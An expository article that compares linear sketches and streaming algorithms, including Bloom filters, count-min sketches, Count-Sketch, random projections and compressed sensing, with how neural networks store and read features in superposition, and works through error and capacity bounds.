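# Linear sketches and streaming algorithms as models of how neural networks compute on compressed features

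## What sketches, streams and features in superposition are

A linear sketch is a short vector that a computer stores in place of a much longer one. Multiplying the long vector by a fixed matrix produces the sketch, which can be used to estimate certain properties of the original, such as the size of its 17th entry, with small errors. Computer scientists developed sketches for data that arrive too fast or in too great a volume to store. Neural networks also have limited space. A layer of a language model holds some thousands of numbers at a time, but it may represent many more properties of the text than that. If so, those numbers are also a compressed vector, and the comparison with sketching raises the question of whether later layers decompress it before using it or estimate only the properties they need.

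### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The resulting numbers are the neurons' activations, and together they form the layer's activation vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, there is also a shared vector at each position in the text, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. (The word "stream" here has no connection with the data streams of computer science.)

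Some neurons in image models respond to curves of a certain orientation and little else. Such specialized neurons seem to be rare in language models, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observes. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French", that a network represents and may use. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three and settles, loosely, on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal test, in which raising or suppressing the feature should change the behavior that goes with it.

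The most common assumption about how networks represent features is that each one has its own direction in the space of activations. Let there be m possible features and d dimensions. Write f_i for the strength of feature i on a given input, and w_i for its direction, a list of d numbers. The activation vector is then a weighted sum of directions:

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_m w_m = Wf

Here W is the matrix whose columns are the directions. If "French" has strength 2, "legal text" has strength 1 and everything else is absent, h is twice the French direction plus the legal one. The features can be complicated functions of the input, and recognizing French may take several nonlinear layers. Only the step from feature strengths to activations is linear. One reason to expect this linearity is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a direction in a single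 step.

### Five directions in a plane

When features do not outnumber dimensions, their directions can all be perpendicular to one another. If they are, and w_i has length one, the inner product of h with w_i (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) equals f_i exactly, because the other features contribute nothing. A single neuron may still respond to more than one feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features start with one neuron each, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

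Superposition is the case in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, m > d. Some directions must then overlap, and an inner product with one of them also picks up the others:

w_i · h = f_i + the sum over all other features j of (w_i · w_j) f_j

The extra sum is the interference. For example, two dimensions can represent five features as arrows of length one, pointing from the center of a regular pentagon to its corners. Neighboring arrows have an inner product of about 0.31, and other pairs have an inner product of about −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the five readings, in order around the pentagon, are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. Adding a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU also sets the two small positive readings to zero, but it lowers the correct reading to 0.69.

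If features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, their arrows add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along arrow 2. Feature 2 alone, at strength 0.62, produces the same vector, so no method of reading the vector can tell the two cases apart.

This is why the idea depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features, k of them, are active on any one input. Shi and colleagues consider the smallest case, where two features share a single number, h = f_1 − f_2, and each is present (with strength 1) independently with probability p. A ReLU applied to h recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers the second. Both readings fail when both features are present, which happens with probability p², so the expected squared error over the two features is 2p². A layer that stores one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other has an expected squared error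 of p. Sharing therefore gives a lower error for any p below one half. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it.

Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions, then output their original strengths after a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In their experiments, a version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, no matter how rarely the features were present.

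Real layers have far more than two dimensions, and the number of almost perpendicular directions can increase exponentially with d. But how many of them a layer can read back reliably depends on k and on the method of reading.

The idea of superposition is older than the 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who note that others had already proposed it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces it to work by Arora and colleagues and by Goh on embeddings, the vectors that networks assign to words and other inputs. Elhage and colleagues contributed what they believed to be the first unambiguous demonstration, a small trained network whose superposition anyone could inspect. They also conjectured that the networks used in practice are noisy simulations of larger, sparser ones. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons fit the hypothesis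 well but do not establish it, because Lecomte and colleagues showed that they can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

### Streams and sketches

A streaming algorithm reads its input once, piece by piece, with a memory much smaller than the input. Muthukrishnan's *Data Streams* introduces the idea with a puzzle. Someone reads out the numbers from 1 to 100 in scrambled order but leaves one out, and a listener has to work out which. The listener can start from 5,050, the sum of all the numbers, and subtract each number on hearing it. What remains is the missing number. This requires remembering only a running total, while ticking off every number would require a list of 100 entries. The total is useful for little else, and doesn't show, for example, whether 12 came before 80.

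The hand count of an election with write-in votes, an example from *Sparse Recovery* (Price, 2020), shows how a linear sketch works. A tally sheet with one line per name soon runs out of lines, because voters can write in any name. The counter can instead draw 100 boxes, fix a rule that assigns every possible name to one of them, and add a mark to the matching box for each ballot without recording the name. The number of marks in a candidate's box is then an estimate of that candidate's votes. It may be too high, because other names share the box (a collision), but the excess is usually small if a few candidates take nearly all the votes. The count-min sketch, a standard tool for such problems, repeats this with several independent rules and takes the smallest estimate.

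Let x be the long vector with one entry for each of the m possible names, and let A be a matrix with one row for each of the d boxes. The column for a name has a 1 in the row of its box and zeros elsewhere. The sheet of tallies is Ax. Other sketches have the same form but use other matrices. Li, Nguyễn and Woodruff (2014) explain in *Turnstile Streaming Algorithms Might as Well Be Linear Sketches* why this form suits streams. When entry i of x goes up by one, the new sketch is the old sketch plus column i of A, so the algorithm never needs x itself. The counter can also subtract a column to withdraw a spoiled ballot. A stream that allows both additions and subtractions is called a turnstile stream, after the gates that count people into and out of a park. The running total in the number puzzle is also a linear sketch, apart from its starting value and sign, and its matrix is the single row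 1, 2, 3, ..., 100.

The formula for an activation vector, h = Wf, has the same form as Ax, and the parts correspond one by one.

| Linear sketch | Layer in superposition |
|---|---|
| long vector x, one entry per item | feature vector f, one strength per feature |
| matrix A | matrix W of feature directions |
| sketch Ax, with d cells | activation vector h, with d entries |
| an update adds a multiple of one column of A | a stronger feature adds a multiple of its direction |
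| query: "how large is entry i?" | readout of feature i |
| error from collisions | interference |

The designer of a sketch knows the matrix A because they choose it, often at random, and keep the rule that generates it. Training produces W, and nobody knows its columns or even has a list of the features they stand for.

Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, uses the same equation to reconstruct a sparse vector from a small number of linear measurements. Price calls this essentially the same problem as sparse recovery from linear sketches, studied by a different community for different purposes. Writers on superposition have mostly compared it to compressed sensing, where the natural goal is to recover the whole vector. A sketch can also be used to look up only a few entries, such as three of the names in the tally sheet example.

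### Three claims

The hypothesis that networks compute on sketches consists of three claims, each stronger than the last, and evidence for a weaker claim does not carry over to a stronger one.

The storage claim is that an activation vector is a linear sketch of a longer, sparse vector of features. It covers only what a layer contains at one moment, not what the network does next.

According to the query claim, later layers use those features by querying the sketch, without ever rebuilding the feature vector. A neuron with weights v computes v · h, adds a bias and applies its nonlinearity. If v lies along the French direction, the neuron responds to French. If v is the sum of the French and legal directions and the bias is suitably negative, it responds to French legal text. The network doesn't need a separate number for every feature in either case. *Sketching and Neural Networks* (2016)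 describes a version in which researchers supply a sketch similar to count-min, and a one-layer network learns to predict a weighted sum of a few entries of the original vector from it. A language model would have to learn the sketch as well as the queries.

The alternative to the query claim is that a layer first unpacks the features it needs, into one neuron each, and then computes with them. This is plausible because a transformer's neuron layers are typically much wider than its residual stream. They have room to unpack some features, though not all of them if features also outnumber neurons.

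The computation claim adds that a layer turns one sketch into the next. The layer takes in Wf and outputs W′g, where g is a vector of new features computed from f, and it computes more of these features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues gave an early example, a small trained network that calculates the absolute values of sparse features with fewer neurons than features. Adler and Shavit (2024) remark in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that most existing work had concentrated on how networks encode features. The term "computing in superposition" has also been applied to queries, which yield an answer but no new sketch. *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) describes the Bloom filter, a sketch that tests whether an item belongs to a set, as the simplest case of computing in superposition, because one comparison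 checks the item against all members at once.

The shared form of Wf and Ax proves only the storage claim, and only if features are linear and sparse. Barez and colleagues review considerable evidence against the claim that all features are linear, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and they regard the linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings. Without sparsity, the equation has almost no content, because when m exceeds d and the feature directions span the space, any activation vector equals Wf for infinitely many choices of f. One choice is special because few of its entries are nonzero.

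Evidence for the two stronger claims has to come from what later layers do, because an observer may be able to read a feature from h that the network doesn't use. A later layer may also use a feature without reconstructing its value to any given accuracy, as Shi and colleagues point out.

### What an observer could list

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behavior through its internal computations, often starts from a list of active features. Sparse autoencoders, for example, estimate this list by learning to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions. The tally sheet shows why such a list may be hard to recover. The counter can use the sheet to estimate Batman's votes reasonably well, but no box contains a list of names. To find the leading candidates from the sheet alone, the counter has to try every possible name, which for a full count-min sketch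 takes time proportional to m log m, according to Price. The task is harder for someone studying a trained network, who starts without either the names or the rule that the counter has.

The network doesn't need a list of its features, because its behavior requires only the queries that training has fixed in the weights of the later layers. If the query claim is right, the features may never exist anywhere in the model in a form that an observer can list, and any recovered list is the observer's own reconstruction, with its own errors. This makes it especially hard to show that something is absent, such as a hidden capability, which Barez and colleagues name among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. The weights that encode the queries would then deserve as much attention as the activations they act on. If layers instead unpack their features before using them, the list exists in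 the neurons that do the unpacking, and the task is to find those neurons.

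## How Bloom filters, count-min sketches and random projections answer queries

A sketch sometimes answers a query wrongly. The frequency and direction of the errors depend on how the items share cells and how the query combines those cells. Every error on the tally sheet is an overcount, but interference in the pentagon can also lower a reading. Computer scientists have worked out the size of both kinds of error for a few standard structures, with short proofs.

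Most of these structures rely on hash functions, which are rules like the one that gave each written-in name its box. The designer picks them at random. Most of the proofs require only that two different items land in the same one of w cells with probability at most 1/w. This probability comes from the random choice of rule, so the bound holds for any data fixed before that choice. Someone who knew the rule could choose items that all collide.

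### Bloom filters

Burton Bloom proposed his filter in 1970. It represents a set and answers only whether item i belongs to it. The filter has an array of d bits, all initially 0, and h hash functions (h here is not the activation vector). To insert an item, the algorithm applies every hash function to it and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. To look up an item, it checks the same h bits and answers yes only if all of them are 1.

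Suppose a Bloom filter has 12 bits and three hash functions, which send "cat" to bits 2, 5 and 9 and "dog" to bits 1, 5 and 12. After both insertions, a query for "owl", with bits 3, 5 and 9, returns no, because bit 3 is still 0. A query for "fox", with bits 1, 2 and 9, returns yes, although nobody inserted it. A query for an inserted item never returns no, because inserting the item sets all its bits and no later step changes a 1 back to 0.

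The rate of false positives follows from counting how many bits are still 0. Inserting k items means choosing a bit hk times. A given bit escapes each choice with probability 1 − 1/d, so it escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/d)^(hk), which is close to e^(−hk/d). An absent item gets a false yes when all h of its bits are 1:

false positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−hk/d))^h

With d = 1000, k = 100 and h = 7, about half the bits are 1 and the false-positive rate is about 0.8%. With more hash functions, more bits have to be wrong at once, but the array also fills faster. The rate would be 9.5% with one hash function and 5.5% with 20. The best choice is h = (d/k) ln 2, which is 6.9 here. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) gives this formula as background to a study of language models. The load matters more than the exact choice of h. With seven hash functions, the rate rises to 14% at 200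 items and 40% at 300.

The number of possible items, m, does not appear in the formula, but the total number of false positives grows with it. If the 100 items come from a million possible ones, checking every possible item returns the 100 true members and about 8,200 false ones. That is too many for the list to be useful, even though the filter is right about more than 99% of absent items. Reducing the expected number of false entries to one would take about 2,900 bits and 20 hash functions.

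A Bloom filter is nonlinear because insertion takes the OR of the old bit and 1. Inserting an item twice therefore has the same effect as inserting it once, whereas a linear sketch would count it twice. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) gives the exact relation between the two. Let x have a 1 for every member of the set, and let column i of A have 1s in the cells of item i. The Bloom filter stores min(1, Ax), which caps each cell at 1. Without the cap, Ax is a linear sketch known as a counting Bloom filter. Queries get the same answers from it if they treat every count above zero as a 1. The counts also make deletion possible, whereas with only bits, deleting "dog" would clear bit 5, which "cat" also uses.

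A query to the counting version therefore takes two nonlinear steps, a threshold on each cell and an AND across the cells. A ReLU can perform the AND. If b_1 to b_h are the counts capped at 1, ReLU(b_1 + … + b_h − h + 1) is 1 when all of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The formula fails on raw counts because different counts can have the same sum. With h = 7, for example, a count of 7 in one cell and 0 in the other six gives the same sum as a count of 1 in every cell.

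### The count-min sketch

A set records only whether an item is present. *An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced the count-min sketch to store amounts, such as votes. The sketch has h rows of w counters, d = hw in all, and each row has its own hash function that assigns every item to one counter in that row. When entry i of x goes up by c, the algorithm adds c to item i's counter in every row. To estimate x_i, it takes the smallest of those counters.

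If no entry of x is negative, each of those counters contains x_i plus whatever the colliding items have added, which is zero or more. None of them can be too low, so the smallest is the closest. The designer chooses an error level ε and a failure probability δ, then sets the width to w = e/ε and the depth to h = ln(1/δ), both rounded up, where e is about 2.718. Write ‖x‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. The guarantee is that

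x_i ≤ estimate ≤ x_i + ε‖x‖₁

where the lower bound always holds and the upper bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof first bounds the error in a single row. Any other item j shares item i's counter with probability at most 1/w, which is at most ε/e, and adds x_j to the counter when it does. The expected excess is therefore at most (ε/e)‖x‖₁. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds e times its mean with probability at most 1/e, so the excess in this row is above ε‖x‖₁ with probability at most 1/e. The smallest counter has an excess that large only if item i's counter in every row does. The hash functions are independent, so this happens with probability at most e^(−h), which is at most δ.

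For ε = δ = 0.01, the sketch needs five rows of 272 counters, 1,360 in total. In an election with 10,000 ballots, the estimate for a given candidate then has less than a 1% chance of being more than 100 votes too high, however many names the voters could have written. An error of 100 is small for a candidate with 4,000 votes but far larger than the true count for a candidate with three. To make the bound hold for a million names at once, the designer can divide δ by a million, which raises the number of rows from five to 19.

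Subtractions, such as withdrawing spoiled ballots from a count, do no harm as long as no final entry is negative. But if x is the difference between two days' counts, an item with an entry of −50 lowers every counter it lands in, and taking the minimum selects the row lowered the most. Cormode and Muthukrishnan therefore use the median of the rows for such vectors. The median can be too high or too low, and they bound its error by 3ε‖x‖₁ with probability 1 − δ^(1/4). For the five-row sketch, this raises the bound on the failure probability from 1% to 32%.

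The same counters can estimate a weighted sum of entries, v · x, which is the kind of sum a neuron computes with its weights. The algorithm makes a second sketch, of the weights v, with the same hash functions. It multiplies the two arrays cell by cell, adds up each row and takes the smallest total. For nonnegative v and x, the result is never too low, and with probability at least 1 − δ it is too high by at most ε‖v‖₁‖x‖₁. Looking up one item is the special case in which v has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If every item in the query has the same fixed weight, the error bound grows in proportion to the number of items.

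Finding the large entries without trying every item takes extra storage. Cormode and Muthukrishnan keep one sketch for single items, one for pairs of neighboring items, one for blocks of four, and so on, which comes to about 20 sketches for a million items. A search starts with the largest blocks and splits only those whose estimated total passes the threshold. If the threshold is 1% of ‖x‖₁, at most 100 blocks of any one size can have a true total that large, so the search takes roughly 4,000 queries instead of a million.

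### Count-Sketch

In a count-min sketch, colliding items all push the count in the same direction. The earlier Count-Sketch, introduced in *Finding Frequent Items in Data Streams* (Charikar, Chen and Farach-Colton, 2002), gives every item a random sign so that colliding items partly cancel.

An algorithm can estimate x_i, the number of times item i has arrived, from a single counter. A hash function s assigns each item either +1 or −1, and the algorithm adds s(i) to the counter whenever item i arrives. To estimate x_i, it multiplies the counter by s(i). Each arrival of item i then counts as +1, because s(i)² = 1. Each arrival of another item j counts as s(i)s(j), which is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Averaged over the choice of signs, the other items cancel and the estimate is correct, but it may be far off for any particular choice. If items A, B and C have counts of 5, 3 and 2 and signs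 of +, − and +, the counter stands at 5 − 3 + 2 = 4. The estimate is 4 for A, which is close, but −4 for B.

More counters with fresh signs would reduce the error, but one very frequent item would still disturb all of them. Count-Sketch therefore uses the same layout as count-min, h rows of w cells, and gives each row its own signs, so a frequent item disturbs only one cell in each row. The query multiplies the cell for item i in each row by the item's sign in that row and takes the median of the h results. Charikar and colleagues chose the median over the mean because item i will still share a cell with a very frequent item in some rows. If five rows give estimates of 19, 20, 20, 21 and 520, the mean is 120 and the median is 20.

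*Lecture 9*, a set of notes from a course on randomized algorithms, derives the error of one row. Another item j lands in the same cell as item i with probability 1/w and then adds x_j or −x_j to the estimate. The products of different items' contributions average to zero, so the variance of the estimate is the sum of x_j² over all other items, divided by w. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity is more than t standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/t². A row with w = 3/ε² cells is therefore wrong by more than ε‖x‖₂ with probability at most 1/3, where ‖x‖₂ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The median of the rows' estimates is wrong by that much only if at least half the rows are, and using a number of rows proportional to log(1/δ) makes the probability of this less than δ.

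So the error can have either sign, and it grows with the Euclidean norm instead of the total. If k entries equal 1 and the rest are zero, ‖x‖₂ is √k, while ‖x‖₁ is k. But the width grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For 10,000 items that occur once each and an allowed error of 10, the two formulas give 2,718 cells per row for count-min and 300 for Count-Sketch. For 16 such items and an allowed error of 0.5, they give 87 for count-min and 192 for Count-Sketch. Random signs help when many small items share a cell, because their contributions partly cancel, but with only a few items there is little to cancel.

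Charikar and colleagues also prove a sharper bound that leaves out the t largest entries. If each row has at least 8t cells, then in any given row, item i shares its cell with none of those t items with probability at least 7/8. The smaller items in the cell are not unusually heavy with probability at least 7/8, and the same is true of their signs not lining up unusually badly. All three conditions hold together with probability at least 5/8. With enough rows, a majority will almost certainly satisfy all three, and the median's error is then at most 8√(T/w), where T is the sum of the squares of all entries outside the top t.

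In a simple case of sparse recovery, the vector has only k nonzero entries. Setting t = k then makes T zero, so rows of 8k cells are enough for the median to be exactly right with high probability.

Count-Sketch was originally applied to search engines, whose operators want to know which queries have become more or less popular. Subtracting one Count-Sketch from another with the same hash functions, cell by cell, gives a sketch of the changes. Each change is estimated by a median of signed estimates, which works for negative changes as well as positive ones.

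### Random projection

Cormode and Muthukrishnan describe all these linear sketches with one template. A sketch is an array in which each item has one cell per row and a multiplier for that cell. In count-min the multiplier is always 1, and in Count-Sketch it is a random sign. If each row has only one cell, all items share it, and d such rows with random signs form a random projection once the result is rescaled.

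A random projection stores the sketch y = Ax, where each entry of A is randomly 1/√d or −1/√d, so every column a_i has unit length. The inner product a_i · y estimates x_i, and every other item j adds interference of (a_i · a_j) x_j to the estimate. A linear readout from a layer in superposition works the same way, except that its directions are learned rather than random.

Each a_i · a_j is a sum of d terms that equal 1/d or −1/d at random, so it has mean zero and variance 1/d. The interference therefore has mean zero, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of x_j² over the other items, divided by √d.

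Suppose d = 1024 and k = 16 features are active with value 1. The readout of an absent feature has mean zero and a standard deviation of √(16/1024) = 0.125. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between absent and present, is four standard deviations away. The interference is a sum of many small terms, so it approximately follows a normal distribution and exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations with probability 0.00003. Of a million absent features, about 32 will pass the threshold. The chance that any of the 16 active features reads below 0.5 is about 0.03%. A list of everything above the threshold would therefore have about 48 entries, two-thirds of them false, even though a query about any single feature is nearly always right.

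Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces the expected number of false entries to 0.8 but increases the chance of missing an active feature to 0.8%. The number of active features has a much larger effect. At the original threshold, eight active features would produce fewer than 0.01 false entries on average, 32 would produce about 2,300, and 64 about 23,000. A single feature can also cause this many errors if it is strong enough. With a value of 100, it would add interference with a standard deviation of 3.1 to the readout of every other feature. In a Count-Sketch, it would corrupt one cell per row, and taking the median would usually filter out the rows where another feature shares that cell.

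The classical theorem about random projections, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, shows that they approximately preserve lengths. In the version that Clarkson and colleagues use, the length of Ax is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the length of x with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that d, the number of entries in Ax, is a suitable constant times log(1/δ)/ε². This d does not depend on the number of entries in x. The proof uses the fact that the square of each entry of Ax has mean ‖x‖₂²/d. The squared length of Ax therefore has mean ‖x‖₂², and the fluctuations average out over the d entries, leaving a standard deviation of at most √(2/d) times ‖x‖₂², or 4.4% for d = 1024. With 16 active features of value 1, the squared length of the sketch gives their number as 16, plus or minus 0.7, without identifying any of them.

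Inner products can be estimated from lengths, because v · x is a quarter of the difference between ‖v + x‖₂² and ‖v − x‖₂². Clarkson and colleagues state that the estimate of v · x from the two sketches has an error of at most ε‖v‖₂‖x‖₂, again with probability at least 1 − δ. This covers any weighted sum of features, with positive or negative weights, as well as comparisons between two sets. If two texts have 16 active features each and share eight of them, the inner product of their sketches is 8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.54.

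These results depend on adding the columns without rounding along the way. Some designs for simple hardware round each entry to its sign. Clarkson and colleagues show that membership tests still work if the algorithm adds all the columns and rounds once at the end, with d proportional to k log m. If it rounds after every addition, the sketch gradually loses information about the early items. After r items, a stored sign matches that of the first item with probability 1/2 + 1/2^r. For ten items this is 0.501, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

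### The same cells, read in different ways

How a sketch is read can matter as much as how it stores features. Suppose the same 1,024 cells are arranged as a count-min sketch with eight rows of 128, again with 16 active features of value 1. An absent feature shares its cell with at least one active feature in about 12% of rows. Its estimate is above zero only if this happens in all eight rows, so the expected number of false entries among a million absent features is 0.04. The random projection, read by inner products, had 32.

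If we average the same eight counters instead of taking their minimum, the readout is linear, but every collision contributes to the estimate, and about 3,500 of the million absent features get estimates above 0.5. The minimum can discard seven rows with collisions as long as one row has none, which no fixed weighted sum can do. However, taking the minimum requires a nonlinear step for each query and a sketch with no negative entries. Nonlinear methods can also extract more from a random projection than linear ones, though they usually need more computation.

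| Structure | Query | Sign of error | Dependence on load | Nonlinearity needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter | Is item i in the set? | False yes only | Rate of (1 − e^(−hk/d))^h for k items | AND over h bits; the counting version first needs a threshold on each cell |
| Count-min sketch | How large is x_i, if no entry is negative? | Too high only | Error bound proportional to ‖x‖₁/w | Minimum over rows |
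| Count-Sketch | How large is x_i, positive or negative? | Either | Error bound proportional to ‖x‖₂/√w; the largest entries mostly drop out | Median over rows |
| Random projection | How large is x_i, or a weighted sum of entries? | Either | Standard deviation of about ‖x‖₂/√d for one entry | None for an estimate; a threshold for a yes or no |

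## How many features a vector can hold, by the way they are read

The number of features that fit into d dimensions depends on how a later layer, or an observer, reads them. When k of m possible features are active, the required width is about k log m in some theorems and nearly k² log m in others. The theorems differ in whether the readout is linear, whether it has to work on every input or only on most, and how error is measured. These choices matter even when just two features share a single number.

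### Two features in one number

Take h = f_1 − f_2 again, with each feature present independently with probability p. Shi and colleagues score each feature by R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance), the share of the feature's variance that a decoder explains. A perfect decoder scores 1, and a decoder that always outputs the feature's average scores 0.

For feature 1, ReLU(h) has a mean squared error of p², as before. The variance of the feature is p(1 − p), which gives

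R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder outputs ah + c for two fixed numbers a and c. The best linear decoder for feature 1 is h/2 + p. When p is small, it outputs about 0.5 if only feature 1 is present and about −0.5 if only feature 2 is. A larger a would bring the first output closer to 1 but push the second further from 0. Each feature contributes half of the variance of h, so the best linear decoder has an R² of exactly 1/2 at every p.

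The low score does not mean that the feature is missing. Checking whether h is above 0.5 gives the right answer about feature 1 unless both features are present. This threshold is a nonlinear step, but it takes very little computation.

For any number m of uncorrelated features with equal variance, the average R² of a linear readout from d dimensions is at most d/m, however sparse the features are. This follows from an error bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues. The map from true strengths to estimates passes through d numbers, so its matrix has rank at most d. The best approximation of that rank to the m × m identity matrix leaves a fraction (m − d)/m of the variance unexplained.

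For a million features in 1,024 dimensions, the cap is about 0.001. Even so, the random projection of this size described earlier, with 16 active features, answers nearly every single query correctly. Each feature is present on 16 inputs in a million, so its variance is about 0.000016. Interference adds a squared error of about 0.016, nearly a thousand times the variance, but this error is still small compared with the gap between 0 and 1 that the threshold has to detect.

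Average squared error also determines whether a network gains anything from superposition. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyzes networks that compress a sparse vector into d dimensions and then reconstruct it. If the output is linear, no arrangement of directions gives a lower error than storing d features in one dimension each. This agrees with the training experiments of Elhage and colleagues.

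Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner then let each output unit cube its reading. Cubing turns an interference of 0.1 into 0.001 but leaves a reading of 1 unchanged. If there are more than d³ features and each is present with probability below about 1/d³, the best network reduces the error by as much as storing d³ features perfectly would, up to a constant factor.

### Recovering the whole vector

The classical theorem of compressed sensing places no restriction on the decoder. With d of order k log(m/k), there is a d × m matrix A such that a decoder can recover every vector x with at most k nonzero entries exactly from Ax. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) credits the result to 2006 papers by Candès, Tao, Donoho and others. The decoder, basis pursuit, picks the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the same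 sketch, and this vector tends to have few nonzero entries.

The proof needs a condition on A, the restricted isometry property. It requires A to preserve the length of every sparse vector up to a small relative error ε:

(1 − ε)‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖Ax‖₂ ≤ (1 + ε)‖x‖₂

If two different vectors with k nonzero entries had the same sketch, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and a sketch of zero. The property rules this out if it holds for vectors with 2k nonzero entries. The pentagon lacks the property, because features 1 and 3 together produce the same vector as feature 2 alone at a lower strength. Suitable random matrices have the property with high probability.

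The width has to grow roughly like k log(m/k) because the vector must hold enough bits to identify which k of the m features are present. Identifying one set of 16 features out of a million takes about 275 bits. If each entry of the vector can take only 16 distinguishable values, it holds at most four bits, so any decoder needs at least 69 entries.

A nonlinear encoder could store the k active features and their strengths as a list of only about 2k numbers. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, points out that such a list is brittle. A small error in an index replaces one feature with an unrelated one, while a small error in a linear sketch changes the estimates only slightly.

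Basis pursuit is a difficult decoder for a neural network to implement because it solves an optimization problem with m unknowns for every input, while a neuron computes one weighted sum. Several layers could approximate the solution step by step. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can implement iterative algorithms for sparse recovery, but adds that nobody knows to what extent language models do this.

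### One linear readout for every input

Garg and colleagues separate two assumptions that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that h = Wf. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a fixed readout vector b_i whose inner product with h is within ε of f_i for every f with at most k nonzero entries, all between −1 and 1. In the sparse recovery paper *Algorithmic linear dimension reduction in the ℓ1 norm for sparse vectors*, Gilbert, Strauss and colleagues use the term "uniformity" for this requirement that one matrix work for all signals at once.

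Under these conditions, a width of order k² log(m)/ε² is enough. For a fixed ε, and k small compared with m, a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is also necessary. The number of possible features can still grow exponentially with the width, but doubling k, the number of features active at once, nearly quadruples the width needed.

The proof that this width is enough uses random directions with entries of 1/√d or −1/√d, and reads each feature along its own direction. Suppose that every pair of directions has an inner product smaller than μ = ε/k in absolute value. Then k active features, each with a strength of at most 1, add less than ε to any reading, even if they all push it the same way. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, limits the chance that a given pair violates this to 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so all of them satisfy it with probability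 at least 1 − δ once

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

Substituting μ = ε/k produces the k².

The proof that nearly this much width is necessary must cover every code and every linear readout, including readout vectors that point in different directions from the features they read. It uses the m × m table of responses b_i · w_j, which has rank at most d. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each readout has to detect its own feature. A theorem by Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has high rank. If d is too small, some readout must therefore respond to some other feature by more than ε/k.

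A readout can respond too strongly to one other feature without harm, so Garg and colleagues look for a readout that responds too strongly to many. They apply Alon's theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features and find that each group contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then shows that there are enough such pairs for at least one readout to respond too strongly to 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign. An input with only those k features, all at full strength, shifts the readout by more than ε even though its own feature is absent, which contradicts the requirement.

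As Shi and colleagues explain, an older argument showed that directions with overlaps below ε/k need a width of order k²/ε², but it left open whether a better readout could do without such small overlaps. The second proof, by Garg and colleagues, rules this out for all linear readouts.

A readout can also have a bias and an activation function, as in a neuron. In this version, each feature is either present or absent, and the readout must be above a threshold exactly when its feature is present. The same order of width is still necessary. An increasing activation function cannot help, because it never reverses the order of two readings. For example, if a ReLU's output is positive for every input with the feature and zero for every input without it, the weighted sum before the ReLU already separates the two groups.

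The two-feature example is consistent with this, although the ReLU made a large difference there. It removed the interference on inputs with a single feature but failed when both were present. R² gives that failure little weight because it happens with probability p². For Garg and colleagues, with k = 2, one such input disqualifies the code.

### One linear readout for most inputs

Vompa drops the requirement that a readout work on every input. In this version, the set of k active features is fixed first, with strengths between −1 and 1, and the directions are then drawn at random from the unit sphere. The readout is the inner product with each feature's own direction. Without noise, all m readings are within ε of the true strengths with probability at least 1 − δ if

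d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

As in a random projection, the interference in one reading is a sum of at most k terms with random signs. Vompa shows that the absolute value of this sum exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Multiplying this by m bounds the probability that the interference exceeds ε in any of the m readings, and setting that bound equal to δ gives the formula.

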